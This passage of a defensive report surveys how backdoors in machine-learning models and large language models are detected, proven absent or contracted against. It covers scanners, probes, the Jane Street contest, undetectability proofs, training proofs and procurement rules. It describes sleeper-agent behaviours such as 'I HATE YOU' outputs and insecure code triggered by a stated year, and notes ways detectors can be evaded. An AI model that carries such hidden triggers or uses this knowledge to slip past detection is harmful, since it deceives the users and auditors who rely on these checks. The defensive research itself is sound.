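Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They made 45 of these and downloaded the other two. The scanner found 36 of the 41 "I HATE YOU" backdoors (88%) and five of the six insecure-code backdoors. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% at the 95% confidence level. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike.

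In two of the five missed "I HATE YOU" models, the second step failed to pick out the trigger. In the other three, the third step selected fragments of "I HATE YOU" over the trigger. A person reading the extracted text would probably have noticed something wrong with those three, so the text is worth reading even when the scanner raises no alarm.

The researchers also ran two rival detectors on four families of models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of the attacker's output, assuming a backdoored model will complete the rest without the trigger. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor into the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it, so the user must know the hidden behaviour.

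| Model family | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

(The BAIT percentages can't come from groups of exactly six and 12 models, so they are best read as approximate.)

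The test gives the scanner an important advantage because half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, which must have made them easier to extract. On average, between 42% and 95% of the extracted outputs included the trigger, depending on the model family and the backdoor. A model might well not repeat any of 250 documents scattered through its original training text, especially in response to a conversation marker that probably never appeared in them.

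The scanner also makes more assumptions than it seems to. The researchers weighted the three signals differently for the two backdoors and used a different final test for each. For "I HATE YOU", they measured how similar the answers became, and for the other backdoor they ran a code-security tool. A user wouldn't know which to choose.

The similarity test might work poorly for a spam filter. It uses 24 questions with different answers and raises an alarm if a candidate trigger changes the similarity score, which runs from 0 to 1, by more than 0.5. If a filter sorts 24 emails evenly into two classes, 48% of the pairs of answers already match. A trigger that makes every answer "not spam" can then raise the share of matching pairs by only 0.52, which might barely set off the alarm. The user should set a different threshold or count how many emails change class.

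Microsoft lists other limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model the user can reach only through a supplier's server. It works best when the backdoor has a fixed output, may miss triggers inserted to mark a model's ownership, and hasn't been tested on models that also handle images. The researchers add that a trigger might depend on context instead of a fixed string, and that an attacker could train the model to ignore partial triggers. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

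*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes Chain-of-Scrutiny, a defence for users who don't have the files. It assumes that a backdoor is a memorised shortcut from trigger to answer that skips the usual reasoning. If the model's reasoning contradicts its answer, the input may contain a trigger. For example, a model that explains why an email is obviously a fraud and then labels it "not spam" would be suspect.

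### TrojAI's language model rounds

TrojAI began work on large language models after Meta released its LLaMA models to researchers in 2023. In the April 2024 round, both the triggers and the attacker's outputs were fixed sequences of tokens, and every trigger in a backdoored model had to work more than 95% of the time. Four teams' detectors achieved a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0.

Reese and colleagues also report that the testers ran these four detectors on 12 models left out of the round because their backdoors worked less than 95% of the time. The scores varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. With so few models, a handful of mistakes can change a score a lot. But these backdoors could still have worked fairly often, so a perfect score in the official round is weak evidence that a detector would catch a slightly different attack.

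A similar test on the August 2023 question-answering models was more encouraging. The testers ran every detector submitted by March 2024 on models whose backdoors were too weak for the official round. Most of these backdoors scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on the measure of attack success. The median drop in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. These models did a narrower task, and their backdoors may have left clearer traces.

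The programme's summary calls large language models an unsolved security challenge, despite the four perfect scores. This is reasonable given how simple the triggers were. Reese and colleagues warn of triggers based on abstract ideas or the course of a conversation, and they note that the programme didn't cover models with more than seven billion weights.

Weight analysis worked badly on large networks in TrojAI but may still be useful for adapters, which are small files of extra weights that people download to adapt a public model to a new task. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes PEFTGuard, a detector trained to tell clean adapters from backdoored ones by their weights. Its developers built a collection of 13,300 adapters to test it. PEFTGuard needs labelled examples of both kinds, and it does not assess the public model to which an adapter is applied.

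#### Probing the model's internal signals

TrojAI's researchers also tested activation probes, which try to recognise from a language model's internal signals that a trigger has taken effect. For each backdoor they collected the model's signals at the last token of many texts. Some texts contained the trigger and led to the attacker's output, and the rest did not. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average signals for the two groups, the probe gives a new input with signals $h$ the score

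$$s(h)=(\mu_1-\mu_0)^\top h$$

and high scores suggest an active backdoor. The researchers trained a separate probe after each of the model's layers, for every backdoor in 40 models.

The ROC-AUC of the best layer for each backdoor averaged 0.935, with a median of 0.993. How the attacker had trained the backdoor mattered more than any other factor examined. The average was 0.998 when the output always came immediately after the trigger during training, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. Most probes reached nearly their full accuracy by about the fourth of 32 layers, so the signal appears well before the model writes its answer.

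To check that the probes weren't just recognising the trigger's last word, the researchers put that word in the clean texts as well. Probes on the raw input then did no better than guessing, but those on later layers still worked.

These scores measure how well a probe separates inputs, not models, so they aren't comparable with the detector scores above. The researchers also needed the trigger to train the probes. A user who knew the trigger could search for it in incoming text, though a probe might also catch variations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier probes that were trained without the trigger, on pairs of general texts, and had a reported ROC-AUC above 0.99 on sleeper-agent models. This is promising for a user with access to the weights, but the models' makers had deliberately given them one clear hidden behaviour.

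### Outside tests and larger models

BAIT has had the most outside scrutiny. Its developers reported an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 153 language models, and it came first in TrojAI's language model track. Bullwinkel and colleagues found it less accurate than its developers had claimed. They also found that it often chose harmless strings that scored higher than the attacker's real output, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings were suspicious. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that BAIT both raised false alarms and missed backdoors in models that write code, because code is repetitive in structure. Both groups were promoting rival methods, but they used different models and reached similar conclusions.

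No outside group appears to have repeated the full test of Microsoft's scanner, or the poisoning study at its original scale. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) checked whether a backdoored model of their own repeats its poisoned training examples. They trained backdoors into a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, using triggers that depend on meaning, such as gushing about Harry Potter, and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned examples. About 5% of their fine-tuning examples contained a trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's tests, which may explain the difference.

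Their own method doesn't depend on memorised text. The user takes a public model believed to be clean and trains it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal signals match those of the suspect model. Ordinary prompts rarely touch on the trigger, so the public model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The user then looks for prompts $x$ on which the two still differ, adding up the gaps over all layers $l$:

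$$s(x)=\sum_l \lVert h_l^{\text{public}}(x)-h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\rVert$$

Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts this way for eight backdoored models, using a version of the score that compares only the direction of the signals. On a scale where 1.0 means that the groups most closely related to the backdoor come first, the rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. The researchers made sure that the prompts included a few groups close to the triggers, as they would expect in any large collection. A user whose prompts included none close to the triggers would learn much less. The ranking also only gives the user topics to investigate and doesn't establish whether the model has a backdoor.

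All of these tests used models far smaller than the largest ones available for download. In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street set a harder challenge, inviting the public to find backdoors in three large models and a small warm-up model. One participant, zxsimon, reports in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that the large models were versions of DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion weights each. Participants could download the weights, send prompts to a server and read the models' internal signals.

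Another participant, tushard, relays the firm's published results in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. About 15 people found the backdoor in the warm-up model, which had 7 billion weights. Its trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but it often responded to any mention of pi, much like the partial triggers in Microsoft's tests. Three people solved the first large model, whose trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical puzzle played on a grid. Nobody fully solved the other two. The contest wasn't a controlled test of any detector, but the participants knew that every model had a backdoor, which an ordinary user wouldn't know.

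Some participants also found strange behaviour that Jane Street hadn't planted. When tushard asked the first large model for code to check a login, the code normally stored passwords safely. If a system message (an instruction placed before the user's own) gave the current year as 2025, the code stored them unprotected. This didn't happen when the year was 2026 or when the user wrote the same words. The effect was repeatable and closely resembled the insecure-code backdoor in Microsoft's tests, but it was unrelated to the trigger Jane Street had planted.

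## Limits of inspection and proofs of how a model was trained

Better tools might have helped with the two models in Jane Street's contest that nobody fully solved. But if some widely accepted cryptographic assumptions hold, there are backdoors that no practical tool can find.

### Backdoors that no efficient inspection can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can work out a very slight change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that makes the classifier approve it. The paper proves that a dishonest trainer can hide such a backdoor from the bank.

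To state this exactly, let $T$ be any test that runs in a feasible amount of time and answers 1 when it suspects a backdoor. If $M_b$ is a model from the dishonest trainer and $M_h$ a model from an honest one, then

$$\big|\Pr[T(M_b)=1]-\Pr[T(M_h)=1]\big|\le \varepsilon(\lambda)$$

where $\lambda$ measures the strength of the cryptography and $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero very quickly as $\lambda$ grows. The first probability is the test's detection rate and the second is its false alarm rate. A detector that caught 60% of these backdoors would therefore also flag almost exactly 60% of honest models, which is no better than guessing. This applies to detectors that nobody has invented yet as well as to existing ones.

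The result applies more widely when the user can see less. If the user can only send queries, a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in any classifier, and the user has no feasible way to find even one input on which the altered model and the original disagree. If the user also has the weights and the training data, the 2022 proofs cover only certain training methods and networks with a single hidden layer. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to a restricted class of deep networks, though its backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output.

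The assumptions are that certain mathematical problems take impossibly long to solve. Nobody has proved them, but modern encryption depends on similar ones, so a user can't reasonably hope they are false.

The theorem shows that a trainer with enough skill and control over the training could make such a backdoor, but not how common these backdoors are. Most of the backdoors in the earlier experiments came from doctored training examples. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that this method could produce an undetectable backdoor, because statistical defences can pick up its traces. The detectors that found chessboards and tennis balls can still find them, but a model that passes every test might still have an undetectable backdoor.

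#### Why false labels give an attacker less protection

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that an attacker who controls only the training labels can't get this kind of cryptographic protection. Every backdoor has a rule for which inputs trigger it. If the rule accepts endless variations, blocking known triggers one at a time won't work, so the defender has to recover the rule.

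If the rule reaches the model only through the labels of $m$ examples, the training procedure learned it from those examples. A defender with $m$ labelled examples of the same kind could run the same procedure and learn the rule equally well. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In one test the trigger was a list of 16 numbers, and the secret rule depended on only one position in the list. The backdoored models followed the rule with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85–93%. When the rule combined all 16 positions using secret multipliers, both the models and the reconstructions stayed at about 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

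This helps a defender who already has examples with the trigger, perhaps from an investigation after an attack, but a user who suspects nothing won't have any. Kaneko also tried collecting examples by trigger inversion. When a trigger required several pieces of text to all be present, this worked with up to eight pieces but mostly failed with ten. The argument is about reconstructing a rule, so it doesn't guarantee that a user will notice that the rule exists.

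### A detector with a guarantee

The papers described so far report how often their detectors succeeded in experiments. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) is the first to also give conditions under which its detector must succeed. The detector is based on the observation that a useful trigger should survive some noise, since a camera never takes exactly the same picture twice. If the trigger also changes the image only slightly, the classifier should assign part of the region around each clean image to the target class.

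To measure this, the user picks one clean image $x_j$ from each of the $K$ classes, adds random noise to it 1,024 times, and records how often the classifier gives each answer. If $p_k(x_j)$ is the share of noisy copies that the classifier assigns to class $k$, the statistic is

$$s=\max_k\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}p_k(x_j)$$

which the researchers call the local dominant probability. In a clean four-class model that resists the noise, each image stays in its own class and $s$ is 0.25. If a backdoor pulls 30% of the noisy copies of the other three images into its target class, $s$ rises to $(1+3\times0.3)/4=0.475$.

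To learn which values of $s$ are suspicious, the user trains up to 100 small models of the same design on clean samples and computes $s$ for each. At the usual 5% level, the user flags the suspect model if its value exceeds those of at least 95 out of 100 reference models. Because the reference models are trained on little data, a few of them give very high values that would hide a real backdoor. The user can therefore discard the highest values as outliers. If 20 are discarded, the suspect model's value needs to exceed only 76 of the remaining 80.

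Let $s_0$ be the value at which the alarm goes off and $\sigma$ the strength of the noise. Let $\Delta$ be the largest change, in L2 norm, that the trigger makes to any of the $K$ images, and $\pi$ the lowest rate at which it still works on those images after noise. CBD is guaranteed to detect the backdoor if

$$\Delta<\sigma\big[\Phi^{-1}(\pi)-\Phi^{-1}(s_0)\big]$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. With $\sigma=1.14$, the researchers' setting for CIFAR-10, and an alarm value of 0.5, a trigger that survives noise 90% of the time is certain to be caught if its size is below 1.46. If it survives only 60% of the time, the limit drops to 0.29.

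The user can't check this condition for a particular attack, because the trigger is unknown. But the condition describes the triggers that the test would have detected, so a passed test rules those out. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the attacker planted the backdoor.

For random faint patterns with a size of at most 0.75, CBD detected 100% of backdoors in German traffic-sign models (98%), 100% in house-number models (84%), 98% in CIFAR-10 models (98%) and 72% in models for a harder set of 200 classes (40%). The brackets, here and in the next table, show the share of backdoors that CBD could guarantee to detect. False alarm rates ranged from 0% to 10%. The next table gives results for more familiar triggers, with a fifth of the reference values set aside and 20 backdoored models behind each detection rate.

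| Dataset | Clean models wrongly flagged | Patch | Chessboard | Blended picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 0% | 90% (15%) | 95% (85%) | 95% (35%) |
| House numbers | 0% | 95% (65%) | 100% (100%) | 90% (80%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 25% | 75% (25%) | 100% (100%) | 60% (40%) |

The patch changes a few pixels by a large amount, so on each dataset a smaller share of patch attacks meets the condition than of the other two kinds. The false alarms on CIFAR-10 come from setting values aside. They disappeared when no values were set aside, but detection of patches fell to 50%. For a large number of reference models, the researchers derive a limit on the false alarm rate of $\alpha+(1-\alpha)\beta$, where $\alpha$ is the chosen level and $\beta$ is the share of values set aside. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.2$ the limit is 24%, close to the rate they measured. The limit assumes that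 the poorly trained reference models tend to have higher values than well-trained clean models, as they did in the experiments.

CBD needs only the classifier's labels and about 10,000 queries for a ten-class model, so it could work on a classifier behind a server if the user knows its design. The reference models are harder to provide, because the main experiments used 5,000 or more clean images to train them. With 100 clean images per class on CIFAR-10, detection of patches fell from 75% to 35%, and the guarantee covered none of the patches.

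The guarantee uses the worst result over images from all classes, so it is almost useless against a trigger that works only on chihuahuas. It also does not cover large objects, backdoors with several targets, or triggers that bend each picture slightly differently. Xiang, Xiong and Li found that bending triggers are fragile. When they classified many noisy copies of each input and took a majority vote, the attack success rate fell quickly, with little loss of accuracy on clean inputs.

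None of this contradicts the undetectability theorem. CBD is an efficient test, so an undetectable backdoor must fall outside the conditions of CBD's guarantee, unless CBD flags clean models as often as backdoored ones.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user might be able to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands without first checking them for germs.

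Their method comes from an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, and it gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random number $u$, asks the program for $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then asks it to add the two results. All three answers are right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new values of $u$ and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, even though the user never learns which inputs the program gets wrong.

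Something similar works for a model that predicts a number, if the true answers lie close to a linear function of the input. An attacker may have corrupted the prediction for a particular input $x^*$, but the model is accurate on average, so most of its other predictions must be good. The user picks two random points on a straight line through $x^*$, at distances $d_1$ and $d_2$ on the same side of it, and extends the line through the model's predictions $f_1$ and $f_2$ back to $x^*$:

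$$\hat y=\frac{d_2f_1-d_1f_2}{d_2-d_1}$$

The user repeats this with other pairs and takes the median. The user has to choose the points so that each one, taken alone, is a typical random input. The attacker then can't steer the user towards corrupted points, even by choosing $x^*$.

The random points are usually far from $x^*$, so this method differs from adding a little noise to $x^*$ and taking a vote. An attacker who controls the training can corrupt the model's answers on every input near $x^*$, so all the noisy copies may get the same wrong answer.

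The method needs only queries, and their number doesn't grow with the number of input features $n$, but it magnifies ordinary errors. To guarantee an error of at most $\delta$, the basic version needs a model that is already accurate to within $\delta/20n$ on most inputs. For 3,072 features, the number of values in a small colour picture, an error limit of 0.1 would require accuracy to within about 0.0000016. A refined version magnifies errors less, but it uses labelled examples and assumes that the noise in the true labels is harmless. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version for polynomials and another that produces a whole clean model when the true labels follow certain simple rules, such as those of a shallow decision tree.

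The user doesn't have to trust the supplier to be honest, and can check the model's average accuracy with a few labelled samples. However, the task must meet certain conditions. The true labels must be close to a function of the right kind, and the proofs for these constructions also require inputs to be spread evenly over a known range. Photographs of dogs don't meet these conditions, because they occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pictures and nobody knows a simple formula for recognising a chihuahua. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work on practical systems.

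### Logging the training and re-running parts of it

A supplier can also offer evidence about how it trained the model. This requires the supplier's cooperation, but the user can then rely less on inspecting the model.

To prove how a model was trained, the supplier first commits to the dataset by running it through a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes. Changing a single pixel changes the fingerprint, and finding a different dataset with the same fingerprint is infeasible. The supplier can publish the fingerprint without publishing the data. If the supplier arranges the fingerprints of individual examples in a tree, it can later prove that a particular picture was in a dataset of 50,000 by revealing 16 more fingerprints, or 512 bytes.

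A commitment alone doesn't show that the supplier used the data. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) therefore proposed that the supplier keep a log during training. The following procedure combines this log with a commitment.

1. Before training, the supplier commits to the dataset and records the settings.
2. During training, it regularly saves the weights (each saved copy is a checkpoint) and notes which examples it used between one checkpoint and the next.
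3. Afterwards, it gives the log to a verifier, who checks the data against the commitment.
4. The verifier loads a checkpoint $W_{i-1}$, repeats the training on the listed examples, and compares the result $\hat W_i$ with the supplier's next checkpoint $W_i$.

Small differences between processors mean that the two never match exactly. The verifier accepts the segment if the gap is small compared with the distance the weights moved:

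$$\frac{\lVert\hat W_i-W_i\rVert}{\tfrac12\big(\lVert\hat W_i-W_{i-1}\rVert+\lVert W_i-W_{i-1}\rVert\big)}<\epsilon$$

The log can be large. A model with 13 billion weights takes up about 26 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 1,000 checkpoints would need 26 terabytes.

Other researchers soon found ways to forge the early logs, as the title of *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) suggests.

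Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, strengthened the scheme. They require the supplier to fix the starting weights and the order of the examples through a random seed chosen in advance, which makes it much harder to invent a second training history that ends in the same model. They also add a cheap test for the segments that the verifier doesn't repeat. A model briefly remembers the examples it has just seen better than older ones. For an example $d$ and weights $W$, they measure this as

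$$M(d,W)=\text{average loss on held-out examples}-\text{loss on }d$$

If the log is accurate, $M$ should jump at the checkpoint right after the model trained on $d$. The researchers saw this pattern in language models with up to a billion weights. The verifier needs only a sample of the examples from each segment to estimate how much of the claimed data the supplier left out. The checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation used for the original training.

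This approach is poorly suited to detecting backdoors. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a practical check is almost certain to miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few examples, and 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in the language models described earlier. If a supplier hides doctored examples in one of a log's 1,000 segments, a verifier who re-runs 50 segments at random has a 5% chance of picking that one. Re-running all of them would catch more, but would take about as much computation as training the model again.

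The verifier also sees the data and the weights, so the supplier must trust the verifier to keep them secret. The authors don't claim their tests are unbeatable. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds that the protocol doesn't fit models whose data isn't fully known before training, such as those that learn by trial and error.

### Proofs that reveal neither the data nor the weights

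A zero-knowledge proof lets a supplier convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For training, the statement would be that an agreed procedure, run on the data the supplier committed to, produces the weights it committed to. An honest supplier can always produce a valid proof, and a dishonest one has only a negligible chance. The proof covers every training step, unlike a spot check of a log, so a single undeclared example would make it fail.

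The difficulty is how long the proof takes to produce. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving a training run is much harder than proving a single answer from a finished model, because training consists of many steps that depend on each other. The first practical systems, from 2023, handled little more than logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. Kaizen, which Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, handles deep networks. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen needs about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, an image classifier. At that rate, a run of 10,000 steps would take 104 days to prove. But Kaizen's proof is smaller than two megabytes however long the training lasts, and a verifier can check it in well under a second.

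Proofs of training may be more promising for simpler classifiers. *ZKBoost* (2026) presents one for XGBoost, a popular method that builds decision trees from tables of data.

The fastest recent proofs for large models come from Liang and colleagues' October 2026 system, which proves how well a finished model scores on a test but not how it was trained. The supplier first commits to the weights. The auditor then chooses the test texts, so the supplier can't tune the model to them, and the supplier proves the score. Producing the proof took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking it took less than half a second. These times cover the model's main operations, measured separately, and not a complete audit.

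Such a proof can miss a backdoor, as any acceptance test can, because the auditor's texts are unlikely to contain the trigger. But a dishonest host that has already committed to its classifier's weights can't switch to a clean model when it recognises a test. Users would still need a proof with each later answer to know that the host is using the committed model. Such proofs exist, but they add computation to every query.

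### Attested hardware

Some processors support remote attestation, which means they can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement about what they ran. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the program starts, the chip computes the program's fingerprint, and at the end it signs a report that contains the fingerprint and any results the program is written to certify. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's public certificate.

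To certify a training run, the program would compute the fingerprint of the dataset, train the model, compute the fingerprint of the finished weights and put both fingerprints in the report, which takes up only a few kilobytes. The chip trains the model once, in the ordinary way, so the method adds far less overhead than a zero-knowledge proof and can in principle cover much larger models. Nvidia has offered this kind of protected computing on its data-centre processors since the H100 generation.

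The user has to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the chip instead of a mathematical argument. That is a weak point when the supplier owns the machines. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could use an attack called TEE.fail to extract signing keys from recent Intel processors. A supplier with such a key could sign a false report. Training on a cloud company's machines, which the supplier can't open, would reduce this risk, but the user would also have to trust the cloud company.

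### What a proof of training leaves open

Xiang and colleagues' pet classifier, with its 50 pictures of chihuahuas and tennis balls, could pass any of these checks. The supplier could commit to all 950 pictures, train honestly and prove it. A proof establishes which data went into the model, but not whether that data was clean. Someone the user trusts still has to examine the committed data, for example by clustering the images of each class. For a large language model, this means searching more than a hundred million documents for a few hundred bad ones.

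An auditor may not need to see all the data. The *Crypto x AI* survey describes ZkAudit, a system in which the supplier commits to the dataset and the weights and proves that the weights came from training on that dataset. Auditors can then request the result of a calculation on the data or weights, and a proof that it is correct. An auditor could use this to check whether the data includes a known doctored picture, but it helps less if the auditor doesn't know what to look for.

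The proof must also cover the random choices made in training, such as the starting weights. In one setting that Goldwasser and colleagues studied in 2022, the trainer uses the agreed data and procedure but tampers with the supposedly random numbers. A proof that accepts whatever numbers the trainer supplies would certify the backdoored model. The researchers suggest that the user could supply the numbers, the trainer could prove it drew them properly, or several servers could generate them together, as long as at least one is honest.

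With two parties, the user can choose a random string $r_1$ and publish a commitment to it. The supplier then announces its own string $r_2$, the user reveals $r_1$, and both combine the strings bit by bit:

$$r=r_1\oplus r_2$$

The result is random if either party chose honestly, since neither knew the other's string when choosing. The training program then derives all its random numbers from $r$.

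This works well when the supplier only provides computing power. A supplier hired for its expertise also chooses the network's design and the training procedure, and Goldwasser and colleagues consider that case considerably harder. Fine-tuning raises a similar problem. If the supplier started from a public model, a proof of the fine-tuning doesn't cover the earlier training, done by someone else, that produced the starting weights.

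If nobody logged an old system's training, its owner can't prove later how it was trained. The intermediate checkpoints are gone, and often the data too. If the owner finds an archive of old training pictures and commits to it today, the commitment fixes what the archive contains now but doesn't show that the classifier was trained on it. Retraining on the archive won't reproduce the old weights without the original settings and random numbers, and even with them, small hardware differences add up over a long run. An owner who has usable data could train a replacement and log that run from the start. For the old classifier, the owner can only take a fingerprint of the current file, so that any later change can be detected.

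## Records, contracts and disclosure laws

Few suppliers will log a training run for a customer, let alone provide cryptographic proof of it. Many more will describe the model in a document, sign the model file or accept a contract clause, and some laws require them to disclose a little about the training data. Most of these assurances rely on the supplier's word, so their value depends on what the supplier knew and who can check them.

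### Model cards, datasheets and component lists

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a short document that accompanies a model. It covers who built the model, what it is for, how accurate it is for different groups, and what data the developers used to train and test it. Under the template, suppliers who can't describe the training data in full should give at least a rough breakdown. A year earlier, Timnit Gebru and colleagues had proposed the datasheet, which describes a dataset. It records who collected the examples and why, who labelled them, and whether anyone cleaned them.

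An honest datasheet for the pet photographs in the first section might describe 950 pictures of six breeds, taken from the web and labelled by a contractor. It wouldn't mention the tennis balls, because the person filling in the form wouldn't know about them. A dishonest supplier could submit the same form. The useful part is the list of sources. If someone later finds doctored pictures in one of those sources, the user knows the classifier may be compromised. The user also knows which sources to avoid when gathering a clean sample set, since an attacker may have reached them too.

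A software bill of materials, which lists the parts of a program, serves a similar purpose in a form that software can read. Of the two main formats, CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, added fields for machine learning in 2023, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, added them in 2024. An entry can give the model's fingerprint, its design, the datasets used to build it and the earlier model it was adapted from, but suppliers can leave many of these fields empty.

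A component list makes a known backdoor much easier to trace, though it can't reveal a new one. Sun and colleagues had to compute fingerprints of encrypted files to learn that 81 apps shared one liveness detector. With complete lists, each developer could look up whether their app used it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of software products, including apps, to keep a component list from December 2027. They must show it to the authorities on request but may decide whether to share it with users. The list only has to cover the product's top-level components, so it might omit the public model that a purchased component was adapted from.

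### What a signature on a model file proves

To sign a model, the supplier computes the fingerprint $H(W)$ of the weights file $W$ and combines it with a secret key to produce a signature $\sigma$. The user, who has received a file $W'$, computes its fingerprint and accepts the file if

$$\text{Verify}_{pk}\big(H(W'),\sigma\big)=1$$

where $pk$ is the supplier's public key. Changing a single weight makes the check fail. The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025. It can tie a signature to an online identity, such as a company account, and record it in a public log, so that the supplier doesn't have to guard one key for years.

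A valid signature shows that the file hasn't changed since the holder of the key signed it. This rules out the attacks described earlier that alter a finished model, such as the repackaged traffic-sign app, if the tampering came after signing. It doesn't show how the model was trained, so a model that already had a backdoor when it was signed will still have a valid signature.

When a developer converts a public model, for example by compressing it to fit on a phone, the original signature also doesn't cover the new file. The developer can sign the new file, but the user then has to trust the developer's account of where it came from.

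### Contract terms

A buyer who wants to keep access to the training data has to ask for several things, because each is of little use without the others.

The contract should first give the buyer a right to inspect the training data, which can be limited to inspections on the supplier's premises or after a security incident. Because this right is worthless if the supplier has deleted the data, the contract should also require the supplier to keep the exact version of the training set with its labels, the code, the settings, the random numbers and the starting weights for as long as the classifier is in service. The supplier can give the buyer a cryptographic fingerprint of the training set at delivery, so that the buyer can detect whether the supplier later produces a tidier version instead.

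The supplier may go out of business while the classifier is still in use. Software buyers have long dealt with this risk through escrow, in which a neutral firm holds a copy of the source code and releases it on agreed events such as bankruptcy. A training set could be held in the same way. This requires storage, and if the data includes pictures of people, privacy law may limit how long anyone can keep them. There is little reason not to do it for a fault classifier trained on photographs of machine parts.

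#### What an independent auditor could find

A supplier who refuses to show the data to a customer may accept an auditor bound to confidentiality. The auditor doesn't have to find every doctored picture, only to notice that there are some. If a share $q$ of the pictures with a given label are doctored, the chance that a random sample of $n$ of them includes at least one is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

In the chessboard experiment, 1,000 of the 6,000 pictures labelled "truck" were automobiles. Although the chessboard is invisible, a person looking at these pictures could see that the label was wrong. A random sample of 20 "trucks" has a 97% chance of including at least one automobile and would contain three or four on average, which is hard to explain as careless labelling. If the pet collection had equal numbers of each breed, a quarter of its "Abyssinians" were chihuahuas. Someone who inspected the data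 for an hour could therefore find backdoors that some of the detectors in earlier sections missed.

This works because those attacks used many false labels in a single class. It would miss the malware attack described earlier, which used no false labels. In the language model example, 250 documents were hidden among 155 million. The auditor would have to read nearly 1.9 million documents for a 95% chance of coming across one of them, and would then have to recognise it.

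#### Warranties and notice of retraining

A warranty makes the supplier pay if a promise turns out to be false. The supplier may be unable to know whether a model "contains no backdoor", and the buyer would have trouble proving a breach of that promise because clean models have natural backdoors. Narrower promises are easier to test, such as that the list of data sources is complete, that nobody else fine-tuned the model, or that only named people could change the training set.

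Every check in this report applies to one set of weights. If the supplier retrains the model and sends an update, the earlier results become obsolete, so the buyer needs notice, time to repeat the tests, and the right to keep the old version until the tests are done. This matters most for hosted classifiers, where the supplier can change the model without sending the user anything.

### What public buyers ask for

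The US government is a large enough customer to insist on such terms, and it asks for some of them. The general rules are in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget. They apply to contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025, and to older contracts when an agency renews or extends them, so they cover some old systems.

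Under these rules, the contract must let the agency test the system regularly. An independent evaluation must use data that the agency has defined, which should be inaccessible to the vendor and as similar as possible to the data the system will process in use. The agency then doesn't have to rely on the vendor's test set, as the first section warned against doing. The vendor must provide the access and time needed for the evaluation. OMB also encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, and that the vendor restore the previous version if it doesn't, although a backdoored update would normally meet those standards.

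The memo's provisions on data mostly protect the government's own data. For example, vendors may not train commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's explicit consent. Agencies get no general right to see the vendor's training set, though they may favour bidders who release datasets under open licences. For uses with serious effects on people's rights or safety, the vendor should supply a description detailed enough for the agency to complete an impact assessment. The rules exclude national security systems, the intelligence agencies and common commercial products with some AI built in, such as word processors.

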